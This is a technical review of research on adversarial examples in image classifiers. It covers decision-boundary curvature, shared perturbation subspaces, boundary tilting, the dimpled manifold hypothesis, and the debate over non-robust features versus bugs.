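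The adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary, both near adversarial images and between pairs of test images. The two networks differed less in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. A smaller experiment on WideResNet-70-16, with ten images and eight directions per image, gave largely consistent results. In *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) trained networks to have low curvature. These networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones, which suggests that flattening contributes to robustness rather than just resulting from it.

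### Opposite signs at the same point

The boundary can have the positive curvature that the theorem requires along some directions even if its mean curvature is negative. On CIFAR-10, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Suppose that 40 of them equal +2, 160 equal −1 and the rest are zero. Their sum is −80, so the mean is about −0.03. The curvature is still +2 along any direction in the span of the 40 positively curved ones. If those 40 directions are the same for most images, random vectors from their span can be universal perturbations, even though the boundary curves slightly away from x on average over all directions.

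Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose their subspace for its positive curvature, and the curvature was strongly positive only when they kept the dimension small. Paiton and colleagues instead looked for directions in which the boundary was close, separately for each image. They did not look for shared directions or measure curvature along universal perturbations, so their negative average curvatures neither contradict nor replicate the earlier result. The evidence for shared positive curvature still comes mainly from measurements on LeNet and cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary, both from 2017.

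### Smooth units and disputed formulas

The Hessian cannot measure how the boundary bends in a network with rectified linear units. It is zero on each flat facet of the boundary and undefined at the creases, where all the bending occurs.

Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with exponential linear units, which replace the sharp corner with a smooth curve, although the units' second derivative still jumps at zero. The switch had little effect on accuracy, with or without adversarial perturbations. According to Paiton and colleagues, the earlier studies used finite differences, dividing the change in gradient between two nearby points by the distance between them. On a piecewise linear network, that change is the sum of the jumps in gradient at the creases between the points, so the result depends on the distance chosen. A longer distance could be more informative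 about universal perturbations, which extend far beyond the nearest boundary point.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that the earlier formulas are wrong. They tested two, one from Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis and one from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature should be 1/R. Both formulas divide PHP by the length of the gradient, but they define P differently. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the correct answer is 0.1, the thesis formula had an average error of 150,000 and the Poole formula had an error of 0.01.

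The objection to the Poole formula is mistaken. In all nine tests, the formula's average error was exactly 1/(dR), where d is the number of dimensions. This is the error that results when d − 1 eigenvalues are correct and the remaining one, which belongs to the normal, is zero. The tests should have excluded that zero because it is not a curvature. Paiton and colleagues' own derivation gives the Hessian restricted to the tangent plane and divided by the gradient's length, which is the Poole formula up to sign.

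The criticism of the thesis formula is correct for the printed version. The formula sets P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ without scaling the gradient to length 1, so P removes the normal component only if the gradient already has that length. The same expression appears in the 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues. The error leaves curvatures along tangent directions unchanged, because P still maps every tangent vector to itself. But it adds a spurious eigenvalue along the normal, which can be large enough to distort the mean curvature. It is unclear from the papers whether the code contained the same mistake. Paiton and colleagues also found a negative bias with their own implementation, which makes it less likely that the earlier bias was an artefact.

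The LeNet test of the curved-boundary theorem has a different weakness. It uses PHP without dividing by the length of the gradient. Omitting this division cannot change the sign of the curvature at any boundary point, but it gives more weight to points where the score gap changes steeply, both in choosing the shared directions and in averaging the curvature along them.

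## What boundary shapes the evidence allows

A boundary whose normals all lie in a small subspace S can still bend, but only within S, because the normal must stay in S as it turns. If the normals lie mostly but not entirely in S, we can conclude much less about the boundary's shape.

### When every normal lies in S

Suppose a two-class network has a smooth boundary whose normal lies exactly in S at every point. Then moving an input any distance perpendicular to S never changes its label.

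To prove this, let z be a boundary point with normal n, and let u be a direction perpendicular to S. Near z, let h be the boundary's height above the tangent plane at z, measured along n. The normal at a nearby boundary point is parallel to n − ∇h, where ∇h is the slope of the height. Both n and n − ∇h lie in S, so ∇h does too and is perpendicular to u. The height therefore does not change along u, and the boundary contains a short piece of the straight line through z in direction u. The same argument applies at each end of that piece, so the boundary contains the whole line. An input x off the boundary therefore cannot reach it by moving along u. If it could, the boundary would contain the whole line through the meeting point, including x.

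The boundary is thus a generalized cylinder, a surface inside S extended in straight lines along every direction perpendicular to S. The network's label depends only on the input's projection onto S.

In three dimensions, take the score gap F(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Its gradient, (−2x₁, −2x₂, 0), always lies in the horizontal plane S. The boundary is a vertical cylinder of radius 1. The input (0.5, 0, 7) is half a unit from the boundary, and moving it up or down doesn't change that distance. If normals are sampled evenly around the cylinder, half of their total squared length lies along each horizontal axis and none along the vertical axis.

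The pipe's cross-section could be a star or a wavy curve, and the normals would still lie in the same plane. If all the normals lie exactly in S, the boundary varies only along directions in S, though its shape there can be arbitrarily complicated. It is flat along every direction perpendicular to S, which fits the finding that most principal curvatures are close to zero.

### When a little of the normal lies outside S

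Measured normals never lie entirely in S. Suppose 95% of a unit normal's squared length lies in S. The part outside S then has length √0.05, or about 0.22. If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation orthogonal to S that reaches it points along this part. Each unit of that perturbation moves the input 0.22 units towards the boundary, so it has to be 1/0.22, or about 4.5, times as long as the minimal perturbation. In an ImageNet-size space, a perturbation in a random direction has to be nearly 390 times as long as the minimal one.

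| Share of the normal's squared length in S | Length of the part outside S | Shortest step that avoids S, relative to the minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 32 |

S would have to hold 99.9993% of the squared length for the best step outside it to be as long as a random one. The LeNet measurements by Fawzi and colleagues imply that 200 dimensions hold at least 41%. At 41%, an attacker who avoided those 200 directions would need a step only 1.3 times the minimal length.

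Unlike an attacker, random noise does not follow the leftover part of the normal. With 95% in S, a random perturbation perpendicular to S would need to be about 1,700 times the minimal length to cross the boundary. Concentration can therefore make a network insensitive to noise outside S while leaving it vulnerable to an attacker there.

An experiment by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, allows a check of this calculation on real networks. They used an autoencoder to approximate the surface on which natural images lie, known as the image manifold, and computed its tangent space near each test image. They then measured how much of an ordinary adversarial perturbation lay in the tangent space, and ran further attacks that had to stay inside or outside it. This subspace differs from image to image, but the formula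 needs only one normal and one subspace at a time. The table compares its predictions with the measured lengths, both relative to the unrestricted attack:

| Dataset | Inside, predicted | Inside, measured | Outside, predicted | Outside, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

On CIFAR-10, the tangent space held only about 3% of the perturbation's squared length. An attack confined to the tangent space still reached the boundary after 1.87 units, compared with 0.30 for the unrestricted attack.

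### Near the data and far from it

The cylinder proof uses the normal at every boundary point, whereas experiments sample normals only at the boundary points nearest to natural images. Suppose, in three dimensions, that one class occupies the region where x₁ is below 1 and x₃ is below 100, and that all its images lie near the origin. Every minimal perturbation points along x₁, so the matrix of sampled normals has rank 1. But moving an image past x₃ = 100 also changes its label, because the boundary has a second face there that the sample does not include.

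The boundary's shape varies from place to place. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary had smaller mean curvatures between two test images than between a test image and an adversarial one. Normals measured close to photographs may therefore be a poor guide even to the boundary midway between two photographs.

Farther from photographs, the evidence is about class regions rather than boundary normals. For a standard ResNet-50, the images that Salvatore and colleagues generated from noise for one ImageNet class had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of 150,528 dimensions. As on CIFAR-10, the boundary could have either few or many normal directions with a ratio this high. A more direct test would compute the normals at boundary points near noise images and measure how much of their length lies in the subspace found from photographs.

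### Isolated pockets

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, like the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this idea with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative and is right about every irrational number but wrong about every rational one. A randomly drawn number is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's accuracy is perfect, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

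If each image had its own unrelated pockets of misclassified inputs, the boundary normals at different images should also be unrelated, and universal perturbations are evidence against this. The distances Paiton and colleagues measured in 2026 are more direct evidence against such pockets. A random line would easily miss small pockets, but they found the boundary at smoothly growing distances along random directions within each image's adversarial subspace. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated nor caused by sharp protrusions of the boundary.

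In some cross-sections, though, the boundary was much farther from the image between two adversarial directions than along either of them. The subspaces around the 100 images also covered at most 50 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Small pockets may exist elsewhere, but we don't need them to explain the adversarial examples closest to these images.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary separates the classes correctly where there are data, but is tilted so that it lies close to the data on both sides. They worked this out for linear classifiers. Let b be the direction from one class's mean image to the other's, and let δ be the angle between b and the boundary normal. If the boundary passes midway between the two means, its distance from each is cos δ times half the distance between them. The boundary is therefore very close to both classes when its normal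 is nearly perpendicular to b.

Tilting the boundary towards a direction in which the images hardly vary can have almost no effect on accuracy. For normally distributed data with variance 1 along one axis and one millionth along another, turning the boundary's normal from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first axis changes only 0.2% of predicted labels. If the class means differ only along the first axis, the same turn reduces their distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

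The prediction is that the normals point along low-variance directions of the data. Tanay and Griffin tested this with linear support vector machines that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. With strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, the normal was about 4 degrees from b. With weak regularisation it was 83 degrees from b, and low-variance directions began to dominate it. Test error was lowest at intermediate regularisation, so they attribute the strongest tilt to overfitting. The normal never leaned towards directions in which the digits did not vary at all, because such directions do not help fit the training data. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that these results extend to deep networks.

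The LeNet measurements by Fawzi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 allow a rough check of the tilting hypothesis. The 200 shared curved directions contain much of the adversarial perturbations but only about 1% of the squared length of the difference between two images, well below the share expected for 200 random directions. Images therefore vary less along these directions than along an average one, as the hypothesis predicts.

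However, they are probably not the directions of least variance. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 principal components hold 95% of CIFAR-10's variance. The other 2,856 average about 0.0018% each, while the 200 curved directions average about 0.005%. The adversarial directions seem to lie outside the few strongest patterns in the images but still carry some variance, much like the tilted normals on MNIST.

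Low variance alone does not explain why S should be small, since CIFAR-10 has thousands of low-variance directions. It also does not settle whether leaning towards them is harmful. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) observe that removing redundant dimensions with principal component analysis does not make networks robust in practice. They study classes that overlap along high-variance directions and can be separated only by also using low-variance ones. In their example, wing length separates most birds from insects, but telling a hummingbird from a large-winged insect also requires looking at the beak.

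Gradient descent learns the low-variance features slowly because the high-variance directions limit its step size. In this model, stopping early leaves the boundary too close to the data, and further training turns the boundary's normal towards the low-variance direction while moving the boundary away. On MNIST, the same turn brought the boundary closer. The effect depends on whether the low-variance direction contains a real gap between the classes or only chance patterns in the training set, and we cannot tell which from the orientation of the normal. Haldar and colleagues report large gains in robustness from long training and from optimisers that correct for the slow learning, though batch normalisation layers reduced these gains.

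### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues describe a boundary that runs almost parallel to the image manifold. Their basic example is a flat sheet of red and blue points inside a three-dimensional cube. The trained network's boundary was a nearly horizontal surface close to the whole sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect. In their model, training first brings the boundary close to the manifold, which they call clinging, and then forms the dimples.

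The normals should therefore point away from the manifold. This makes them nearly parallel in the three-dimensional example, but it constrains them only weakly in high dimensions. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder had a 128-dimensional code, which leaves 2,944 independent directions perpendicular to the manifold at each image. If the manifold curves, those directions also change from one image to the next. The model alone therefore doesn't imply that the normals share a small subspace.

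Melamed and colleagues proved that such sharing arises when the manifold is flat. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained only on data in a linear subspace P. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a linear combination of data vectors, so the part of the weights perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value. Moving any input in P along one fixed direction perpendicular to P can then flip its predicted label. The sign of the move depends on the label, and its length depends on the input.

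The frozen weights also give the gradients at different inputs a shared component. The part of each gradient perpendicular to P is a signed sum of the frozen weights of the active units, and the universal direction is the same kind of sum over all units. When P leaves out many more dimensions than there are units, the frozen weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. If half the units are also active for each input, about half the squared length of this part of the gradient lies along the universal direction.

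The proof of the universal direction requires far more unused dimensions than hidden units. For a CIFAR-size input it allows at most eight units, which Melamed and colleagues regard as a limitation of their technique. Their experiments suggest the mechanism is more general. In three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights moved the boundary further away perpendicular to the data but had almost no effect along the data. In their low-dimensional examples, small starting weights or regularisation made the boundary almost perpendicular to the data subspace, which makes it nearly a cylinder, with S inside P. The same data can therefore lead to boundary normals that point away from the data or along them, depending on the starting weights. The case of curved manifolds remains open.

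The evidence from real images is weaker than it first appears. Shamir and colleagues found that perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so are random vectors, because the manifold has few dimensions. The table gives the approximate share of squared length in the tangent space, calculated from their ratios:

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Adversarial perturbation | Random vector |
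|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 3.3% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which perturbations avoided the manifold more than random vectors do. Shamir and colleagues also point out that the part of the perturbation along the manifold accounted for 2% to 8% of the change in class scores. For a flat boundary, that share should roughly equal the same part's share of the perturbation's squared length, so the figure adds little independent support.

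The autoencoder may also be too coarse for this test. Its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.9 units from the originals by one reported figure, or about 0.55 units going by the reported mean squared error. In both cases, the approximate manifold was further from the image than the decision boundary, which was 0.30 units away. It is hard to show that the boundary stays close to the manifold when the error in locating the manifold is larger than the distance between them.

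Shamir and colleagues also measured the average distance from test images to the boundary while training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, as their model predicts. A boundary that tilted towards the data early in training could produce the same curve.

The two pictures are also hard to separate by how adversarial training changes the loss gradients. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which would confine the loss gradients to the image manifold. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which would also turn the gradients towards the manifold.

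Curvature might distinguish a dimpled boundary from a tilted flat one. A dimple curves around its image, so the dimpled manifold model implies positive curvature along directions within the manifold, while a tilted flat boundary has no curvature. The negative mean curvature measured near natural images does not distinguish the two, because it averages over thousands of directions, most of them off the manifold. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, still treats the dimpled manifold as a hypothesis that needs theory, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls the cause of adversarial examples an open problem.

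## Whether networks classify with the same directions that attacks exploit

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks rely on their shared adversarial directions to recognise ordinary photographs, and that their accuracy and vulnerability are therefore linked. If this is right, removing those directions should make a network less accurate. If the directions are instead an accident of training, a better training method might remove them without reducing accuracy.

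### Class scores along curved directions

Jetley and colleagues looked for curved directions associated with a single class c. They took images that the network assigned to other classes and used DeepFool to move each one to the boundary with c. At each boundary point, they computed the Hessian of f_c − f_j, where j is the image's original class. They averaged the Hessians over the images and took the eigenvectors of the average.

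With the scores subtracted in this order, a positive eigenvalue means the boundary tends to curve around the images. A long enough step in either direction along the eigenvector should then move most images into class c. Steps along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue should move images out of class c, and steps along one with an eigenvalue near zero should not change the classification.

They tested this on four combinations of network and dataset, including Network in Network on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on CIFAR-100. They moved images along the directions, recorded the class scores, and found all three effects. For example, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer made Network in Network classify it as a frog, and the same stripes had this effect on images of other classes. A second pattern made the network stop recognising frogs.

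When Jetley and colleagues plotted the frog score against the step length, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score is therefore approximately a sum,

f_c(x) ≈ G(s) + H(x⊥),

where s is the image's component along the direction and x⊥ is the rest of the image. The network responds to the stripes in much the same way whatever else the image shows, which is why a single perturbation can work on most images. Because each direction favours a particular class, this also explains why universal perturbations push images towards a few dominant labels.

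G was roughly symmetric about some point s₀, so adding a pattern had a similar effect to subtracting it. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn this symmetry from the contrast in natural images, where a bird can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. Networks trained on MNIST may be an exception, because its digits always have the same contrast.

A symmetric response would also link the curved directions to the boundary normals. Suppose G(s) = a(s − s₀)²/2. Its second derivative is a and its slope is a(s − s₀), so the squared slope, averaged over images, is a² times the images' mean squared distance from s₀. A strongly curved direction therefore contributes a lot to the gradients, unless nearly all the images lie close to s₀. This may be why Jetley and colleagues got similar results from a singular value decomposition of DeepFool perturbations, which uses no second derivatives.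 Another possible reason is that they did not project the Hessian onto the tangent plane, so its eigenvectors can have components along the normals.

### Classifying with part of the image

Jetley and colleagues tested which directions the networks use to classify ordinary images. They subtracted the mean image, projected each image onto a subspace spanned by d directions per class, which discarded the components outside it, and measured the unchanged network's accuracy on the result. They also measured how much of the length of several kinds of adversarial perturbation lay in the same subspace.

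In many cases, a few of the most curved directions were enough to give most of the accuracy, whether the curvature was positive or negative. The flattest directions gave lower accuracy. The adversarial perturbations also had more of their length in the subspaces that gave higher accuracy.

Some of this agreement is unavoidable. As d grows, the subspace fills the input space, so accuracy and the attacks' share both rise to their maximum for any choice of directions. Comparing curved and flat directions at the same d is more informative. Jetley and colleagues also confined DeepFool to each subspace and found that it needed shorter perturbations in subspaces that contained more of the image. This result has a similar weakness. Each larger subspace contains the smaller ones, so as d grows, the projected image cannot get shorter and the minimal perturbation cannot get longer.

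Training and test accuracy were nearly equal along the most curved directions and diverged only along less important ones. If the network had learned the most curved directions by memorising its training images, they would not have helped it classify test images. This is evidence against overfitting as the main source of adversarial directions, at least in these networks.

Jetley and colleagues conclude that any defence that suppresses these directions must lose accuracy. They illustrate this with AlexNet on ImageNet. They shrank 2,000 test images and enlarged them again to 227 pixels per side before classification, which removes fine detail. They then applied the same resizing to images with DeepFool perturbations computed on the original network:

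| Pixels per side after shrinking | Accuracy | Perturbations' squared length kept | Labels changed, original length | Labels changed, ten times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 69% | 32.8% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 54% | 35.6% | 95.7% |
| 120 | 51.8% | 43% | 36.2% | 92.9% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 35% | 41.7% | 88.3% |

Accuracy fell, and the longer perturbations changed most labels, though they were no more than about 2% of the image's length. An attack that accounted for the resizing was as effective as before.

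However, shrinking the images to 100 pixels removed 65% of the perturbations' squared length but only a sixth of the network's accuracy. AlexNet can therefore keep most of its accuracy without most of what DeepFool exploits. Jetley and colleagues also did not retrain the network on resized images, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Their experiments show which directions a trained network uses, but another network might reach the same accuracy with different ones.

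### Perturbations as features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the vulnerability comes from the data. In their account, images contain patterns that help predict the label, even for new images, but a small perturbation can reverse these patterns.

For two classes with labels y = ±1, they define a feature as any function f(x) of the image, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for a positive ρ, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ. It is γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some positive ρ, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

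They also study a model in which such features determine the boundary normal. The two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the most accurate classifier is linear with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose that μ = (1, 0.1) and that the standard deviations along the two axes are 1 and 0.1. Each axis alone separates the classes equally well, but the weights are (1, 10), so the normal points 84 degrees away from the first axis. The classifier is right 92% of the time, but each class mean is 0.2 units from the boundary. Using the first axis alone would increase that distance to 1 unit but reduce accuracy to 84%. Here the normal tilts towards a low-variance direction because the tilt improves accuracy on new data, whereas Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest tilt to overfitting.

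In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and assigned each training image a new label t. They perturbed each image slightly so that the network classified it as t, then trained a second network on the perturbed images with the new labels, which look wrong to a person. They tested the second network on unmodified images with their true labels.

With t chosen at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. Another version set t to the next class in a fixed order. A network that learned only the visible content would then get nearly every test image wrong, but this one classified 43.7% correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random t and 64.4% with the fixed order.

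To do this well, the second network must have learned something that perturbations towards the same class share and that unmodified images of that class also contain. What they share need not lie in a linear subspace, so the experiment is evidence that shared, useful patterns exist, but not that they are low-dimensional.

### Leaks, copies and bugs

A perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and with random labels, no opposing signal cancels this out. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten robust features of the randomly relabelled images, and it classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With the fixed relabelling, the same method gave 6.8%, worse than guessing, so leakage does not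 seem to explain the 43.7% accuracy.

Eric Wallace suggested in another reply that the second network copies the first through its labels, which is called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the copied features could not help on real test images unless they predict the label. The experiment also worked when the second network had a different architecture, so it cannot have copied the first network's weights.

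The fixed relabelling also tests whether adversarial directions are merely correlated with useful ones. A feature could be the sum of a robust, predictive pattern and a fragile pattern that carries no information, in which case an attack would reverse only the fragile part. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the second network would then learn to associate the predictive pattern with the wrong label, and would fail on the test images.

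Some perturbations carry no useful information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten others, trained from different random weights, at the correct label. The perturbations fooled the first network about 99% of the time but a newly trained network less than 2%. Ordinary perturbations of the same size fooled the new network 52% of the time under a max-norm limit and 83% under a Euclidean one.

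Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both relabelling experiments. The table shows accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, with the Euclidean version of Nakkiran's attack in the middle column:

| Training images | Original experiment (2019) | Non-transferring attack (2019) | Repeated (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbations, random labels | 63.3% | – | 62.0% |
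| Ordinary perturbations, shifted labels | 43.7% | 33.2% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring perturbations, random labels | – | – | 11.3% |
| Non-transferring perturbations, shifted labels | – | 2.8% | 7.8% |

Networks learned almost nothing about the true classes from perturbations that fool only one network. Nakkiran calls these perturbations bugs and gives an example where they arise from overfitting. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can tolerate changes of 0.9 to each pixel, but a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels classified almost every image differently after changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one epoch avoided the problem.

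Ilyas and colleagues had already said that adversarial examples can have other causes, so the disagreement is mostly about how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by showing each image, before and after an attack, to four more networks trained from different random weights. If the attack barely changed these networks' outputs, the perturbation was counted as a bug of the attacked network. Under one threshold for that change, 51% of successful perturbations against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were bugs when each pixel value could change by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale. The share fell to 32% at a limit of 3, 10% at 5, and 0.1% at 8.

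These figures matter for the shared normal subspace because researchers measure it with minimal perturbations. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 1 gives a Euclidean length of 0.22, and Paiton and colleagues found the boundary of a normally trained ResNet-50 within 0.25 of nearly all test images. So minimal perturbations may be a roughly even mixture of bugs and useful features. The mixture could differ somewhat because Crawford and colleagues aimed each attack at a chosen class, while a minimal perturbation leads to the nearest class.

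Non-robust features may be useful only for classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) scores how useful features are under four ways of training a network, including supervised classification and diffusion models, and keeps the lowest score. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features scored 0.31 and robust ones 0.79. This doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose claim is about predicting labels.

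### Training the directions away

Testing a retrained network with old perturbations can be misleading, because the network may have become vulnerable to new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this problem by computing new universal perturbations after each round of fine-tuning VGG-F. The new perturbations still changed at least 76% of labels every time, and the error on ordinary images rose slightly. They did not compare the new perturbations with the old ones, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning left most of the original subspace in place or replaced part of it.

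Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) had more success in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They noticed that universal perturbations aimed at one class concentrate the activity in a network's deep layers on fewer neurons. This lowers the activity's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread. Their method perturbs a small set of clean images to lower the entropy in the same way, then fine-tunes the network to classify them correctly, all without computing any universal perturbations.

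After fine-tuning, the old perturbations' success rate at producing their target label fell from 79.4% to 2.8% across seven networks, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. When Sun and colleagues recomputed the perturbations on six of the fine-tuned networks, the average success rate was 23.6% (range 5.8% to 40.9%), compared with 81.3% before fine-tuning. The new perturbations still caused many other errors, with average accuracy at 48.6%, compared with about 79% on clean images.

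Sun and colleagues believe their method reduces the correlations in the decision boundary that universal perturbations exploit. But they did not compute the singular values of the boundary normals, and a decision boundary farther from the inputs would also weaken the perturbations.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, target a subspace directly, though a different one for each image. If z is the input to a layer of rectified linear units, the layer's output equals (I − vvᵀ)z, where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. Substituting this expression in every layer splits the network's response to an image into a fixed linear map and a correction whose rank is at most the number of such layers. Passing each v back through the weight matrices gives the matching directions in pixel space. A small convolutional network on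 MNIST has seven of these directions in a 784-dimensional input space.

The attacks relied heavily on these directions. Removing the seven directions from perturbations found by AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, cut their success from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Johnson and Rim then trained a network with a penalty on the output changes associated with its seven directions, and ran AutoAttack afresh. The table shows accuracy by perturbation length, as a share of the image's length:

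| Perturbation length | Ordinary training | Subspace penalty | 40-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| 0.1 | 71.5% | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 76.0% |

The penalty made the network more robust without reducing its accuracy. This seems to contradict Jetley and colleagues, but MNIST is so easy that a loss of accuracy would hardly show, as Johnson and Rim acknowledge. They attribute the weaker results for longer perturbations to the expansion, which describes the network only close to each image. They do not report how much of the new attacks' length lay in the retrained network's seven directions, so we cannot tell whether the attacks now used other directions.

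Crawford and colleagues provide a better test of which directions a network can lose without becoming less accurate. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each pixel value by at most 1, it cut the share of bugs among successful perturbations from 51% to 9% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. An earlier study they cite found no loss of accuracy on clean images. But the method did not protect the useful features, since the average length of the perturbation needed to change them stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61, but accuracy on clean images was 87.8%, compared with 94.1% for the standard network. The accidental part of the vulnerability thus seems removable with little loss of accuracy, while reducing the reliance on useful but fragile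 features lowers accuracy on this dataset.

Networks can also learn new fragile features when the original ones are missing from the data. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the features used by an adversarially trained network. They started from unrelated images and adjusted each one until it produced the same activations in that network's last hidden layer as a real training image. Ordinary training on this set produced a partly robust network, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

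When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most 3, compared with 3.7% for a standard network and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one. At a limit of 8, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. By the same threshold as before, only 6% of the successful perturbations at that limit were bugs. Most of the others changed features that other networks trained on the same set had also learned. Crawford and colleagues suggest this happens because robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, which ordinary training can pick out again.

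## Where the shared directions come from: data, architecture and training

Researchers have proposed four sources for the shared directions: features that separate the classes, the architecture, gradient-based training, and the crowding of many features into few dimensions. These explanations lead to different predictions about a network retrained from new random weights.

### Features that separate the classes

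A network might place its boundary close to an image only along directions that help tell the classes apart. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) tests this by measuring the distance to the boundary within different subspaces. In each subspace, a version of DeepFool confined to that subspace searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

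The first experiment used an artificial task in 100 dimensions. One randomly chosen direction separated two classes, and the other 99 contained only noise. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers learned the task perfectly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 for perturbations perpendicular to it. If the boundary is flat, the informative direction accounts for about 96% of the squared length of the boundary's normal, compared with 1% for a random direction. The remaining 4% doesn't have to come from a complicated boundary, since a linear classifier fitted to a finite sample also picks up some noise.

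Nobody knows the informative directions of real photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in different frequency bands. They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies are pixel-level detail. For LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far away at high ones. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. The differences disappeared when they used a random basis.

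To test whether convolutional networks are biased toward low frequencies whatever the data, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary moved with the data, so that it was close at high frequencies and far away at low ones. The new distances did not exactly mirror the old ones, so the architecture may also have some effect.

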